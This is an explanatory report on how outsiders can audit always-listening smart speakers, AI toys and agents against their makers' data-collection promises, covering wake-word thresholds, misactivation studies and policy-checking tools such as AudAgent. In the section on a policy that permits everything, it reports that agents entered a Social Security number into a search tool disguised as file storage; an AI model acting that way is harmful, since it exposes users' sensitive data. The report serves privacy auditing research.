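# Verifying that always-listening AI devices keep to their stated data collection limits

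## How always-listening devices decide what to record

An always-listening device keeps its microphone on so that it can react without a button press. Smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo are the most familiar kind, and some smart glasses, talking toys and home robots work the same way. Because such a microphone could pick up every conversation in a room, makers state limits on what they record, send, keep, use or share, and when. The usual promise for a speaker is that sound stays on the device until somebody says the wake word, the word or phrase that should start a recording, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". To check that promise, people outside the company need to know something about what happens to a sound between the microphone and the maker's servers.

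### From microphone to server

Sound first enters a rolling buffer, a small area of memory where new audio continually overwrites old audio. According to Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), the Echo's buffer is in temporary memory, and no audio is recorded to storage on the device. Google's speakers hold audio snippets of a few seconds, according to Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant*.

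A device recognises its wake word only after the word has been spoken, so it also uses the buffer to retrieve the sound of the word. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, a set of rules for manufacturers who build Alexa into their own products, requires each upload to include the wake word and the 500 milliseconds of sound before it (8,000 samples at 16,000 samples a second), which help the system judge background noise. This earlier sound can include what people in the room were saying before anyone addressed the device.

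A small speech recogniser, called the wake-word detector, continuously reads the buffer. *Hey Siri*, a 2017 article by Apple's Siri team, describes how the company's detector works. The software divides the sound into frames of a hundredth of a second and feeds about twenty frames at a time to a neural network. The network estimates the likelihood of each of about twenty speech sounds. The software then adds up the values for the sounds of the wake phrase, in the order they should occur, to get a running score for the whole phrase. If the score passes a threshold, the device activates.

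On an Echo, activation starts an upload. Amazon's servers then check for the wake word again with more computing power, a step called cloud verification. Some audio has already left the home by the time this check runs. If the servers find no wake word, they stop processing and end the stream. Otherwise they transcribe the request and act on it. The recording and transcript go into the activity log, the list of recordings or requests that a maker shows to the account holder. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists the choices for saved recordings: automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, or no saved recordings at all, in which case Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days. Amazon also uses these interactions to train its machine-learning models, and deleting a recording does not undo the training. People review what the company calls "an extremely small sample" of the interactions.

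Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that no audio goes to the cloud "unless the device detects the wake word". This condition depends on the detector's output, not on what anyone actually said. If a line of television dialogue scores above the detector's threshold, it counts as a detection, and the resulting upload doesn't break the promise as worded. An activation when nobody has said the wake word is called a misactivation.

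Some Echo owners could once keep their requests off Amazon's servers by processing audio on the device, an option available on three models, according to The Washington Times (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that Amazon withdrew the option on March 28, 2025, and moved those customers to a setting under which recordings go to the cloud and Amazon deletes them after processing. Outsiders have a much harder time checking that Amazon deletes recordings than checking that a device doesn't send them, because the deletion happens inside Amazon's own systems.

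### Why fewer missed wake words mean more misactivations

The device misses a real wake word when the detector's score for it is below the threshold, and it misactivates when another sound's score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses, but it can only increase misactivations. No threshold prevents both errors entirely, because real wake words don't always score higher than other sounds. A mumbled "Alexa" in a noisy kitchen may score low, while "election" and "Alexis", two of Amazon's own examples, may score high.

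The maker therefore has to compromise between false alarms and missed wake words. Engineers often set a limit on false alarms, then miss as few wake words as they can within it. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) set their threshold to allow at most 0.5 false alarms an hour. On new recordings, their full-size detector produced 0.47 an hour and missed 4.51% of wake words. In a home with six hours of talk and television a day, a limit of 0.5 an hour would allow three false alarms daily. Apple's team aimed for a far lower rate in 2017, and tested on thousands of hours of audio to estimate rates as low as one false alarm a week.

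The exchange can be steep. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, worked at Samsung with 3,667 real interactions from a commercial voice assistant, 1,309 of them unintended. Their baseline filter examined each interaction after transcription and blocked it if the filter's confidence that it was unintended reached a set level:

| Confidence needed to block | Clear, intended requests accepted | Unintended activations blocked |
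|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 94% | 55.31% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 25.44% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 2.83% |

Only 100 requests counted as clear, so the figures in the middle column are rough. But the 2,258 requests with noise or other problems showed the same pattern, and their acceptance rate rose from 79.05% to 99.78%. To let through the last few genuine requests, the filter also had to let through nearly every mistake.

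Better information can reduce the trade-off. When Saraswat and her co-authors added a memory of how users had reacted to earlier mistakes, the filter at the 0.90 setting accepted slightly more clear requests (98%) and blocked 40.72% of the unintended activations. Waiting also helps. *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection*, by Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues at Apple (2020), describes a detector that accepts clear cases after 0.3 seconds and holds doubtful ones for two seconds. The delay affected only 3% of genuine wake words and cut misses by 66%, with no increase in false alarms.

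Most designs use two detectors in sequence, mainly to save power. The first is small, runs all the time and has a lenient threshold so that it misses little. A larger one then rejects the false alarms. *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles* (López, Luque and colleagues, 2023) describes a system whose always-on stage needs 144,400 operations, compared with 456.6 million for running the stronger model continuously.

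The location of the second detector matters a great deal for privacy. If it runs on a server, the device uploads audio every time the lenient first stage raises a false alarm. In a later article on its voice trigger, from the time of iOS 17, Apple described a series of checks that run entirely on the device on recent hardware, ending with one on the full request. If one of these checks catches a false alarm, the audio need never leave the phone.

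### Inside an Amazon Echo, 2019–2020

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed outside account of such a system in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*. They took full control of a first-generation Echo with software from October 2019 and decrypted its traffic, which let them read the detector's scores, ranging from 0 to 1, and see how the speaker used them.

| Detector score | Light | Audio sent to Amazon |
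|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Off | None |
| 0.1 to 0.57 ("near miss") | Off | None |
| Above 0.57, cloud verification fails | On for about 1–2 seconds | At least 1–2 seconds |
| Above 0.57, cloud verification succeeds | On until the exchange ends | The whole request; easily 10 seconds or more after a misactivation |

The threshold dropped from 0.57 to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to detect then. A sound that scored 0.5 would therefore cause an upload while music was playing but not in a quiet room.

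The third row is a problem for a maker's promise to limit collection, because Amazon's second check worked as intended and the speaker still sent about half a second of earlier sound, plus the second or so it took to say the supposed wake word. In its rules for manufacturers, Amazon says that the service "discards the utterance" in such a case. But Schönherr and her colleagues found that Amazon showed these rejected triggers to the account holder, under the label "Audio was not intended for Alexa", so it evidently kept some record of them.

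Researchers found that the Echo sent Amazon data that a promise about audio would not cover. Amazon stored 50 acoustic fingerprints of known broadcasts on the Echo to stop its own commercials from setting off speakers. The speaker regularly reported matches to Amazon, and matches like these could reveal what a household watches.

The Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. The researchers concluded from network traffic patterns that the other assistants they tested did the same, except for Xiaomi's. That speaker appeared to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word for a second check, without switching on its light.

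These figures describe one speaker on old software, and Amazon may have changed every threshold since. But the design has lasted. Amazon's current FAQ still describes cloud verification, and its rules for manufacturers, last updated in November 2023, still require the half second of earlier sound.

### Four ways to start listening

A device can use push-to-talk instead of a wake word to start sending audio to the server. The user presses or holds a button, and the device does not need to analyse sound between presses. Only an accidental press can trigger a recording by mistake, and everybody in the room can easily understand when the device records.

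The third mode, the follow-up window, adds to the wake word. After each answer, the device keeps listening for a while so that the user can continue without repeating the phrase. Jungco (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home Now Lets You Talk Without Saying ‘Hey Google’* that Google brought this to its Gemini for Home assistant in April 2026, with a window of a few seconds. In the assistant's separate live chats, Google keeps the microphone open until 15 seconds pass in silence. Amazon turns on its version, Follow Up Mode, when a customer joins Alexa+, the newest form of Alexa, and leaves it on if the customer quits Alexa+. The company concedes that Alexa can mistake other talk for a request, for instance when someone asks a question, hears the answer and then talks to another person.

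During a follow-up window, a device accepts requests without a wake word, so an auditor can't use a missing wake word to tell a stray remark from a proper request. Before calling an activation a mistake, the auditor has to know whether the window was open and which other triggers were on. Owners can set some Echo devices to react to smoke alarms or breaking glass, and with Amazon's Emergency Assist subscription, a detected sound can lead to an upload.

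In the fourth mode, continuous listening, the device processes everything it hears for as long as it is on. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) surveys overhearing agents, which depend on this mode. These are systems built on language models that follow a conversation between people and offer suggestions or take actions without anyone addressing them. An agent might put a diagram on the board while a teacher talks, or add a meeting to a calendar once colleagues have agreed on a time. Products such as Bee and Compass already collect transcripts through the day and send their owner a summary in the evening. Zhu and Callison-Burch consider smart speakers a promising platform for overhearing agents because millions of households already own them.

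A wake word does not limit always-listening agents. Some designs restrict when the agent works. It may start only when someone presses a button, run only in certain places or during scheduled meetings, or wait for the user to upload a finished recording. The button limits recording less than ordinary push-to-talk does, because the agent may need a rolling buffer of recent conversation to understand the request. In that case, pressing the button also captures what people said beforehand. An agent can also work entirely in the background, updating its memory without making any suggestions, and nobody present would notice.

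Zhu and Callison-Burch recommend removing personal details from stored data, encrypting local recordings, offering processing on the device and telling everyone present when recording is on. They leave bystander consent as an open problem. They write that current systems mostly either record only if all participants agree or record by default and assume that anyone who objects will stay away. Neither approach works very well in shared spaces at home, such as a family kitchen.

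### Five points at which a limit can fail

Whichever mode a device uses, its maker can break a stated limit at five points.

- Activation: the device starts responding when, by the maker's own description, it should not have. Misactivations belong here. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, counted up to 0.95 an hour when they played television shows to smart speakers.
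- Capture: the device takes sound or images into its memory beyond the few seconds it needs to listen for the wake word. This can happen without any upload.
- Upload: audio leaves the device at a time, or in an amount, that the maker ruled out. Xiaomi's unlit near misses would be a case if the company had promised to send nothing before the wake word.
- Retention: the maker keeps recordings, or transcripts made from them, for longer than it said.
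- Use or sharing: the maker puts the data to a purpose it did not state, or passes it to someone it did not name. Training, advertising and human review all fall under this point, as does the text that Amazon may send to the outside developers of Alexa's add-on "skills".

Some of these points are much easier to observe than others. Dubois and colleagues used three observable signs that a device has activated. A light shows that the speaker is interpreting sound, a burst of network traffic shows that it is transmitting, and a new entry in the activity log shows that the company has stored a recording. A device can capture sound without uploading it and without producing any of these signs. The log is supplied by the company under audit, and it does not show what the company does with a recording afterwards.

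## Turning a privacy policy into claims that can be tested

A device that uploads a conversation breaks a stated limit only if its maker promised that it wouldn't, so an audit begins with the maker's promises. Makers spread these over several documents and seldom write them in a testable form. The auditor has to collect them and rewrite each one so that some observation could prove it false.

### Saving promises before they change

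The auditor saves dated copies of the privacy policy, the help pages, the packaging text and the app-store label, which the developer fills in to briefly summarize its data practices. The auditor also records the country, language, software version and account settings, because a promise may hold for only some of them.

Amazon's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" option, which kept the audio of requests on the device until March 2025, was a promise of this narrow kind. It was available only to US customers whose devices used English, and only on the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it. Boing Boing's *No more opting out of Alexa getting your voice recordings for AI* (2025) reproduced the company's email to those customers.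 Amazon said it was ending the option because Alexa's new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

Until March 28, 2025, an Echo Dot with "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" switched on would have broken Amazon's promise by uploading a recording of a spoken request, but from that date the same upload broke no promise because Amazon had withdrawn the setting. An auditor who had only the newer help pages would find no breach and no sign that the owner had bought a device with a stricter limit. It therefore makes sense to test a device against the wording in force on the day of the test, and to keep a separate list of limits the maker has withdrawn since the sale.

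Smaller differences in wording also matter. Amazon's UK help page, *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings Automatically*, says that customers who choose not to save recordings can still review transcripts for 30 days. The US page, *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*, says that transcripts remain "until they've been inactive for 30 days". Under that rule, a chat that somebody keeps returning to might never expire. The two countries may have different rules, or Amazon may have changed its practice between the two versions. An outsider can't tell which without dated copies of both pages.

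### From a promise to a claim

The auditor then goes through the documents sentence by sentence and restates each promise under five headings: data type, trigger, destination, time limit and purpose. Keeping the headings separate prevents the common mistake of reading a change in one as a change in another. Boing Boing reported that Echo owners could no longer opt out of having their recordings train Alexa's AI, but the passage it quoted from Amazon's email was about where the company processes requests. That is a change of destination, so the auditor would need to check the purpose separately.

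Some headings will stay empty, and it is useful to know which ones. For example, "We delete your recordings" leaves open when the maker deletes them and whether it keeps the transcripts.

The next things to look for are vague words, such as "may", "partners" and "as long as necessary". A few vague phrases are harder to spot because they sound firm. Amazon writes that its devices "are designed to detect only your chosen wake word". A misactivation doesn't refute this, since a device can fail to do what its designers intended. Amazon's promise that the microphone "cannot receive power" while the microphone-off button's red light is on is much easier to test. Opening the speaker and measuring power reaching the microphone while the light is on would refute it.

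The auditor also looks for contradictions between documents. In its response to a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, Amazon stated that customers can choose not to have recordings and transcripts saved at all, but its help pages describe transcripts that remain after a customer has made that choice. A transcript found a week later would contradict the first statement but fit the second, so the auditor should report the contradiction and ask the company which statement is correct.

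Finally, the auditor labels each claim by who can check it. For example, a fictional talking bear called Bruno might be sold with this promise: "Bruno records for ten seconds after you say 'Hey Bruno'. We delete audio within a day, and we share nothing with advertisers."

| | Recording | Deletion | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | Sound from the microphone | Audio; transcripts not mentioned | Everything, including transcripts and device identifiers |
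| Trigger | Somebody says "Hey Bruno" | Not stated; presumably the end of the recording | None; the promise always applies |
| Destination | Not stated | Not stated; presumably every server that holds a copy | No advertising company |
| Time limit | Ten seconds | 24 hours | None |
| Purpose | Not stated | Not stated | Any |
| Observation that would refute it | Bruno uploads words spoken 15 seconds after the wake word, or uploads speech when nobody has said it | A recording from Monday still plays in the parent's app on Wednesday | Bruno or its app sends data to an advertising company's server |
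| Who can check it | Outsiders, for uploads; recording without an upload requires opening the toy | Outsiders can catch a failure; only the maker's records can confirm success | Outsiders, for direct connections; sharing between servers requires the maker's records |

The recording claim has the same loophole as Amazon's promise about uploads. If Bruno wrongly detects its wake word in "hey, you know", the maker may count the ten seconds from that detection. The auditor can write down both readings of the claim before testing and report the result under each.

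A single surviving recording would refute the deletion claim, but a recording's absence from the app proves little, because a copy could still be on a server that the parent can't see. The advertising claim is also hard to confirm, because a test in the home can't detect data that the maker's server passes on later.

### Settings are promises too

The promise a company makes about a privacy setting takes effect when the owner switches the setting on. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, audited the settings of Google Home, Alexa and Siri in September and October 2025. They used new accounts on a Google Home Mini, an Echo Dot and a MacBook Air, and noted the software versions. The Alexa app went through four versions during the audit.

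Three evaluators gave each assistant 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven usability criteria and the ten principles of Canada's private-sector privacy law. Three people aged 18 to 24 then attempted privacy tasks.

| | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of privacy controls (out of 14) | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Canadian privacy principles (out of 20) | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Combined score (out of 1) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
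| Average time to turn off voice history | 95 s | 103 s | 140 s |
| Average time to verify a change | 50 s | 29 s | 60 s |

The scores differ only slightly, and the times are only illustrative because the study had three participants. Participants verified a change faster on Alexa than on the other two assistants, yet turning off Alexa's voice history could take up to 36 hours to take effect, which confused them. De Clark and colleagues counted a change as verified once the interface confirmed it, and did not test whether the assistants' traffic or stored data changed afterwards. Likewise, they gave all three assistants full marks for safeguards because the makers described their encryption clearly.

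Nobody in the study measured the 36-hour delay, either. Amazon gives the same figure on its UK help page, so the delay is part of the stated limit. If an auditor switches off saving, speaks a test phrase an hour later and finds it in the activity log, that is not a breach. The proper test is to wait 36 hours and then speak a new phrase. The delay still matters to a family that changes the setting just before a private conversation, because any recording of it may be saved.

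### Comparing policies with behaviour automatically

Researchers have automated much of this reading for phone apps. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) describes software that turns each sentence about data into four parts: who acts, what they do, which data and who receives it. "We share personal information with advertisers" becomes (we, share, personal information, advertisers). The software also identifies which terms include others, so it uses a phrase like "demographic information, such as your age and gender" to classify age as demographic information.

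PolicyLint can find contradictions between general and specific statements. The developer of one recipe app denied collecting personally identifiable information, then mentioned collecting email addresses later in the same policy. A general statement followed by a specific denial, such as "we collect personal information" and then "we do not collect your name", is usually harmless because the denial just makes an exception. The software found apparent logical contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 app policies. A person still has to read each apparent contradiction in context, which the researchers did for 510 of them. Several companies corrected their policies after the researchers contacted them.

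A policy can be free of contradictions and still be untrue. For their next tool, PoliCheck, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared policies with what 13,796 Android apps actually sent. They ran the apps on modified phones, decrypted the traffic and recorded each data flow as a pair, the type of data and the company that received it. PoliCheck sorted the 45,603 flows by how the app's policy dealt with them:

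| Disclosure | What the policy contains | Data flows |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The exact data type and recipient | 223 (0.5%) |
| Vague | Only broader terms, such as "information" or "third party" | 25,578 (56.1%) |
| Omitted | No matching statement | 14,409 (31.6%) |
| Incorrect | A statement that the flow does not happen | 1,930 (4.2%) |
| Ambiguous | Statements that contradict each other | 3,463 (7.6%) |

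Up to 42.4% of the apps had at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure. The figure is an upper estimate because PoliCheck sometimes missed disclosures that ran over several sentences. The researchers checked 153 results by hand and found 139 correct, but only 18 of the 25 supposed omissions were correct.

The app for the toy Furby BOOM! made one of the incorrect disclosures. Its policy stated that it did not send the device ID to any third party, but the app sent the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset, to Unity, the company behind its game engine. Andow and colleagues estimated that earlier tools that ignored who received the data could have wrongly passed third-party flows in 38.4% of the apps.

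Later researchers extended the method. *OVRseen* (2021) applied PoliCheck to virtual-reality headsets and included the policies of third parties that an app's policy mentioned. Bui, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps*, added the purpose of each data flow, which PoliCheck had left out, and found inconsistencies in 69.66% of about 23,100 apps. Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2022), in *PoliGraph*, linked statements from across a whole policy in a graph. An extended version used a language model to read the policy and captured more of its text.

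None of this is easy to apply to a speaker or a toy. PoliCheck tracked names, locations, phone numbers and identifiers, but not sound. It also needed control of the phone to decrypt traffic, and makers of closed devices rarely give outsiders that control.

### AudAgent

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) extends the comparison to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web search or an email service. Voice assistants and AI toys increasingly work in a similar way. The paper's tool, AudAgent, checks an agent against a privacy policy while the agent is running.

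Zheng and colleagues define compliance formally. They treat a policy P as a set of entries with five parts: a data type *d*, the way the company collects it, the purpose, the third parties who may receive it and how long the company keeps it. Anything the agent does with data has the same five parts. The agent complies if

P ⊨ (*d*, *c*_col, *c*_pro, *c*_dis, *c*_ret)

The symbol ⊨ means that the policy, properly interpreted, permits the whole combination. An agent that is allowed to send an email address to a calendar service, but sends it to a search engine instead, violates the policy even though the other four parts are acceptable.

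To build P, AudAgent gives the policy to four language models separately and keeps the entries that at least three of them found. If each model is right with probability α and *m* of *M* models vote for an entry, the probability that the entry is correct is

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2*m* − *M*))

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this gives 0.94. The formula assumes that the models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if they share much of their training data.

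While the agent works, a local program called Presidio searches its messages for personal data. AudAgent records where each item came from, whether the agent used it in the task, who received it and how much time passed between its collection and its latest appearance. It then matches specific terms to the policy's broader ones, so an email address counts as contact information. For each data type, a state machine advances as the agent meets each condition. If the machine cannot advance, AudAgent reports a violation and can also block the action.

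In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details. AudAgent flagged the agent when it tried to put the friend's email address into a web search, which the user had forbidden. The checks added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to the task, depending on the model.

Detection was less reliable. On 100 prompts containing personal data, AudAgent found 75% of the items, and 86% of its detections were correct, for a combined F1 score of 0.80. On a harder set of 100 samples, it found 52%, with an F1 score of 0.57. The paper's proof that data passing the checks complies with the policy assumes that AudAgent detects every relevant item, which it did not do in these tests.

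Voting can also discard useful entries. Only one of the four models found the category "Temporary Chat Data" in OpenAI's policy, where it appeared in the section on retention. A three-vote rule discards such an entry, although an auditor would want it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may read policies better, but a majority can still miss an entry that one model finds.

AudAgent reads the messages that pass between the user, the language model and the tools, so it needs access to the agent as it runs. Zheng and colleagues assume that the program coordinating these exchanges runs on the user's computer. In a closed toy, much of that coordination may happen on the maker's servers, where outsiders can't read the messages. The maker would then have to run AudAgent itself or give an evaluator access.

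Even with such access, AudAgent can't confirm deletion, because it infers retention from the last time an item appears. If an address reappears after 40 days, the agent has broken a 30-day limit, but if it never reappears, the company may have deleted it or may have kept it without using it. AudAgent works on text, so an auditor would first have to transcribe a device's audio.

### A policy that permits everything

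The formal definition awkwardly allows a maker to turn some breaches into compliant practices by adopting a broader policy. If the new policy permits everything the old one did and more, every practice that complied before still complies. At the extreme, nothing a device does can breach a policy that permits all collection, for any purpose, by anyone, forever.

PoliCheck counted a data flow as consistent with a privacy policy even if the policy disclosed it only vaguely, and such flows made up more than half of the total. Some policies stated little more than that third parties collect "information", which would cover a live recording of the living room.

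Zheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked four agents to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to enter it into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents used the tool without a warning. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the four companies' policies explicitly protected these numbers, so the researchers added a rule to AudAgent, which could then block the attempts.

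Compliance and data minimisation therefore need separate tests. Suppose Bruno records for 12 seconds instead of the ten its policy allows, while a rival bear records all day under a policy that lets its maker "collect audio to improve our services". Bruno fails the compliance test and the rival passes, even though the rival collects far more audio. To test minimisation, the auditor checks whether the toy could do its job with less data, which requires experimenting on the product as well as reading its policy.

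AudAgent's purpose label doesn't settle that question, because it marks data as relevant if the agent uses it later in the task. A bear that attached a child's full name to every request would pass, even if the answers were just as good without the name.

### Three suspects

Before testing, the auditor has to decide whom to suspect, because that determines which evidence to trust.

The mildest assumption is that the maker means to keep its promise but the product is faulty. For example, the wake-word detector makes mistakes, or a deletion program skips a server. The maker's own activity log and the device's light are then useful evidence, because nobody designed them to mislead. Either can still be faulty, so the auditor compares the two. Amazon, for example, promises a visible or audible signal whenever an Echo detects its wake word, and lists false wakes in the customer's history. The auditor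 would investigate any light without a matching entry, or any entry without a light.

A careless supplier is harder to catch, because an honest maker may give a wrong answer without knowing it. This could have happened with Furby BOOM!, whose app ran on Unity's engine and sent the identifier to Unity, but the traffic can't show whether the toy's maker knew. Andow and colleagues ask whether developers understand what data their suppliers' code collects, but don't answer the question. If an auditor suspects a supplier, they trace every connection from the device and its app to the company that receives the data, and ask the maker which outside services its servers use.

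A deceptive maker could leave entries out of the log, keep the light off, or store recordings and upload them after the test. Evidence against such a maker has to come from something it doesn't control, such as the auditor's own network equipment or a microphone circuit the auditor has opened and measured. Neither of the two recent audits uses such evidence. De Clark and colleagues accepted the interface's confirmation that a setting had changed. Zheng and colleagues assume that model providers and tool services are "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the agreed steps but may look at whatever data they receive.

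An improper upload breaches the policy whatever caused it, but how much a clean result shows depends on what the test assumes about the possible cause. If Bruno runs for 50 hours in a laboratory without an improper upload, that is fair evidence against a frequent fault. It is weak evidence against deliberate collection by a maker whose toy can recognise a laboratory and hold back uploads there.

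## Measuring how often devices activate by mistake

The most direct way to measure misactivations is to play a device many hours of speech that doesn't contain its wake word and count its activations. Two research teams did this on a large scale in 2019 and 2020, and an auditor can still use most of their methods. Dubois and colleagues played television shows to seven smart speakers in the US and six in the UK. Schönherr and colleagues played television, news and read speech to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers.

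### The test, step by step

The auditor first chooses what speech the devices will hear. Television offers many voices, and its captions show roughly what the actors said at each moment. Dubois and colleagues chose it for these reasons over scripts read by researchers, which would have been slow and limited to a few voices, and audiobooks, which usually have one narrator and don't resemble conversation. But television has music, sound effects and written dialogue, so the results may not hold for a family talking over dinner. Collections of read speech come with exact transcripts, though people read aloud differently from how they talk. Live speakers sound natural but can't repeat a sentence in exactly the same way, so the auditor can't easily confirm what set the device off. Tests in real homes are the most realistic but the hardest to control.

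Next, the auditor isolates the devices from other sounds. Dubois and colleagues put theirs in an insulated cabinet, and Schönherr and colleagues used a soundproof chamber with a loudspeaker about a metre from the devices. Dubois and colleagues also reset every smart speaker to its factory settings and gave it a new account, in case it had adapted to earlier voices. They kept the smart speakers' volume at the minimum to limit interference from replies.

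The auditor then plays the speech and logs every activation. Both teams detected activations mainly from the speakers' lights, which one team filmed and the other monitored with light sensors. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the lights agreed closely with the makers' logs. The auditor also has to check that the devices still work, because a speaker that has crashed will show no mistaken activations. Schönherr and colleagues regularly played all the wake words and restarted the speakers if one failed to respond properly. Dubois and colleagues restarted theirs before every episode.

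Some activations will be correct because a character said the wake word, and the auditor has to remove these. Dubois and colleagues searched the captions from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after each activation for the exact wake word. This rule can count too many mistakes or too few. It counts an activation caused by "Alexandria" as a mistake, but it discards a real mistake if somebody says "Alexa" 15 seconds later. In the other study, two people reviewed a video of each activation and discarded those caused by related words such as "Alexander" and "computerized". They also set aside 62 cases in which newsreaders had said "Amazon", 49 times about the company and 13 times about fires in the rainforest. These cases aren't misactivations, but nobody was talking to the speaker either, so an auditor would do well to report them separately.

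Finally, the auditor replays the passages that caused activations. Both teams did this ten times for nearly all their speakers. The replays show how reliably a sound activates the device, but even if an activation can't be reproduced, the device may have recorded somebody the first time.

### Where "0.95 an hour" comes from

Dubois and colleagues used 217 episodes of 12 shows, which contained 134 hours of audio and just over a million words. They played every episode twice in the US, starting in November 2019, and twice in the UK, starting in January 2020, for 536 hours in all.

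Their highest rate, 0.95 misactivations an hour, comes from one speaker, one wake word and one show. A second-generation Echo Dot that responded to "Echo" had ten distinct misactivations during *Riverdale*, which ran for about ten and a half hours:

10 misactivations ÷ 10.5 hours ≈ 0.95 an hour

The ten misactivations come from two plays of the show, but the calculation includes its running time only once. If every misactivation had happened in both plays, the speaker would have activated 20 times in 21 hours, and the hourly rate of 0.95 would be correct. If each had happened in only one play, the rate would be 10 in 21 hours, or 0.48. The true rate is probably closer to 0.48, since most misactivations in the study rarely repeated.

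The figure is also the highest of 132 combinations (11 pairings of speaker and wake word, each with 12 shows). Each combination had only a few events, so the highest rate will be partly luck, and the totals for all 12 shows are more useful. The Invoke, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant, had 54 distinct misactivations, the Echo Dot with "Echo" had 53 and Apple's HomePod had 51. Dividing by 134 hours gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 an hour. If each event happened in only one play, the rates would be half as high. In a home with 35 hours of television a week, the Invoke would misactivate about 7 to 14 times a week.

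Some published figures differ from these. On their project page, Dubois and colleagues attribute the 0.95 to a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, but the paper gives the Home Mini's highest rate as 0.60, during *The Big Bang Theory*. Science Focus' *Alexa, how often do you listen in?* reported an average of 1.5 to 19 activations a day per device, based on preliminary results that the researchers replaced after improving their analysis.

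The ranking of shows also depends on whether misactivations are counted per hour or per word. Across all the devices, *The West Wing* caused the most per hour (4.26), but *Narcos*, which has about half as many words per minute, caused the most per 10,000 words (6.21). Many of the *Narcos* misactivations came from Spanish dialogue. A rate per hour of television would therefore be a poor guide for a bilingual household, and an auditor should also report the number of words and the languages.

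The median length of these activations was four seconds or less, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to record part of a private conversation.

### Twelve days of audio and eleven speakers

Schönherr and colleagues prepared 24-hour samples and played each one twice. Five came from television shows, four from news programmes and three from collections of read speech, a total of 288 hours. They also played a 24-hour sample of CHiME, a set of recordings from real dinner parties. Their English-language speakers had these misactivations:

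| Wake word | Television (120 h) | News (96 h) | Read speech (72 h) | Total (288 h) | Dinner parties (24 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 94 | 44 | 59 | 197 | 1 |
| "Alexa" | 31 | 22 | 46 | 99 | 1 |
| "Computer" | 31 | 9 | 37 | 77 | 3 |
| "Amazon" | 38 | 12 | 7 | 57 | 10 |
| "Echo" | 18 | 4 | 21 | 43 | 0 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 3 | 2 | 11 | 16 | 7 |
| "Hey Siri" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

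The totals shown here and used below cover 288 hours and match those in the paper's text. The sums in the paper's results table also include the dinner parties and are slightly higher, for example 100 for "Alexa" and 23 for Google.

The ranking was quite different for the dinner parties. Cortana, by far the worst speaker on the other audio, misactivated once, while Google's speaker misactivated seven times in one day of audio, compared with 16 times in the other 12 days. These numbers are small, and the party guests spoke less than people do in the other samples. Still, the dinner parties were the only real conversation in the study, so the ranking from television and read speech may not predict which speaker will misactivate least in a family's kitchen.

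The ranking also depends on which activations the auditor counts. For many of the speakers, about half of the misactivations passed cloud verification, but only 8 of Cortana's 197 did. Cortana had about twice as many misactivations as "Alexa" in total, but far fewer that passed cloud verification. Schönherr and colleagues couldn't see the servers' decisions for most speakers, so they inferred them from replies, light patterns and whether the light stayed on for more than two seconds. Cortana's other 189 misactivations probably still sent some audio to Microsoft for verification.

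The results also varied by language. The German phrase "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), common in weather forecasts, tended to activate speakers listening for "Amazon", and the Chinese word for "big brother", *dàgē*, often activated those listening for "Echo". The same episodes of *Modern Family* activated speakers listening for "Computer" nine times in English and once in German. The researchers found no noteworthy difference between male and female voices.

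### Why the two studies disagree

Schönherr and colleagues found that about 75% of misactivations on the Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of ten replays. Dubois and colleagues found that most misactivations appeared in fewer than a quarter of their runs.

Much of this difference could come from how the teams selected events. Schönherr and colleagues used the replays to confirm triggers and excluded any that never recurred, while Dubois and colleagues kept one-off events. If a sound has a 10% chance of activating a speaker each time it plays, the chance that it fails in all ten replays is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Confirmation by replay would therefore exclude about a third of such sounds. The sounds that remain are more repeatable on average.

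The delay between tests may also have mattered. Dubois and colleagues ran most of their replays in February 2020, three months after the first US tests, and some sounds that had reliably activated the Echo Dots no longer did. The team suspected that Amazon's speakers were adapting to what they heard. Some decline was likely even without adaptation, because a sound may have activated a speaker twice in a row by chance. But chance affects every brand, and strong declines were much more common on the Echo Dots.

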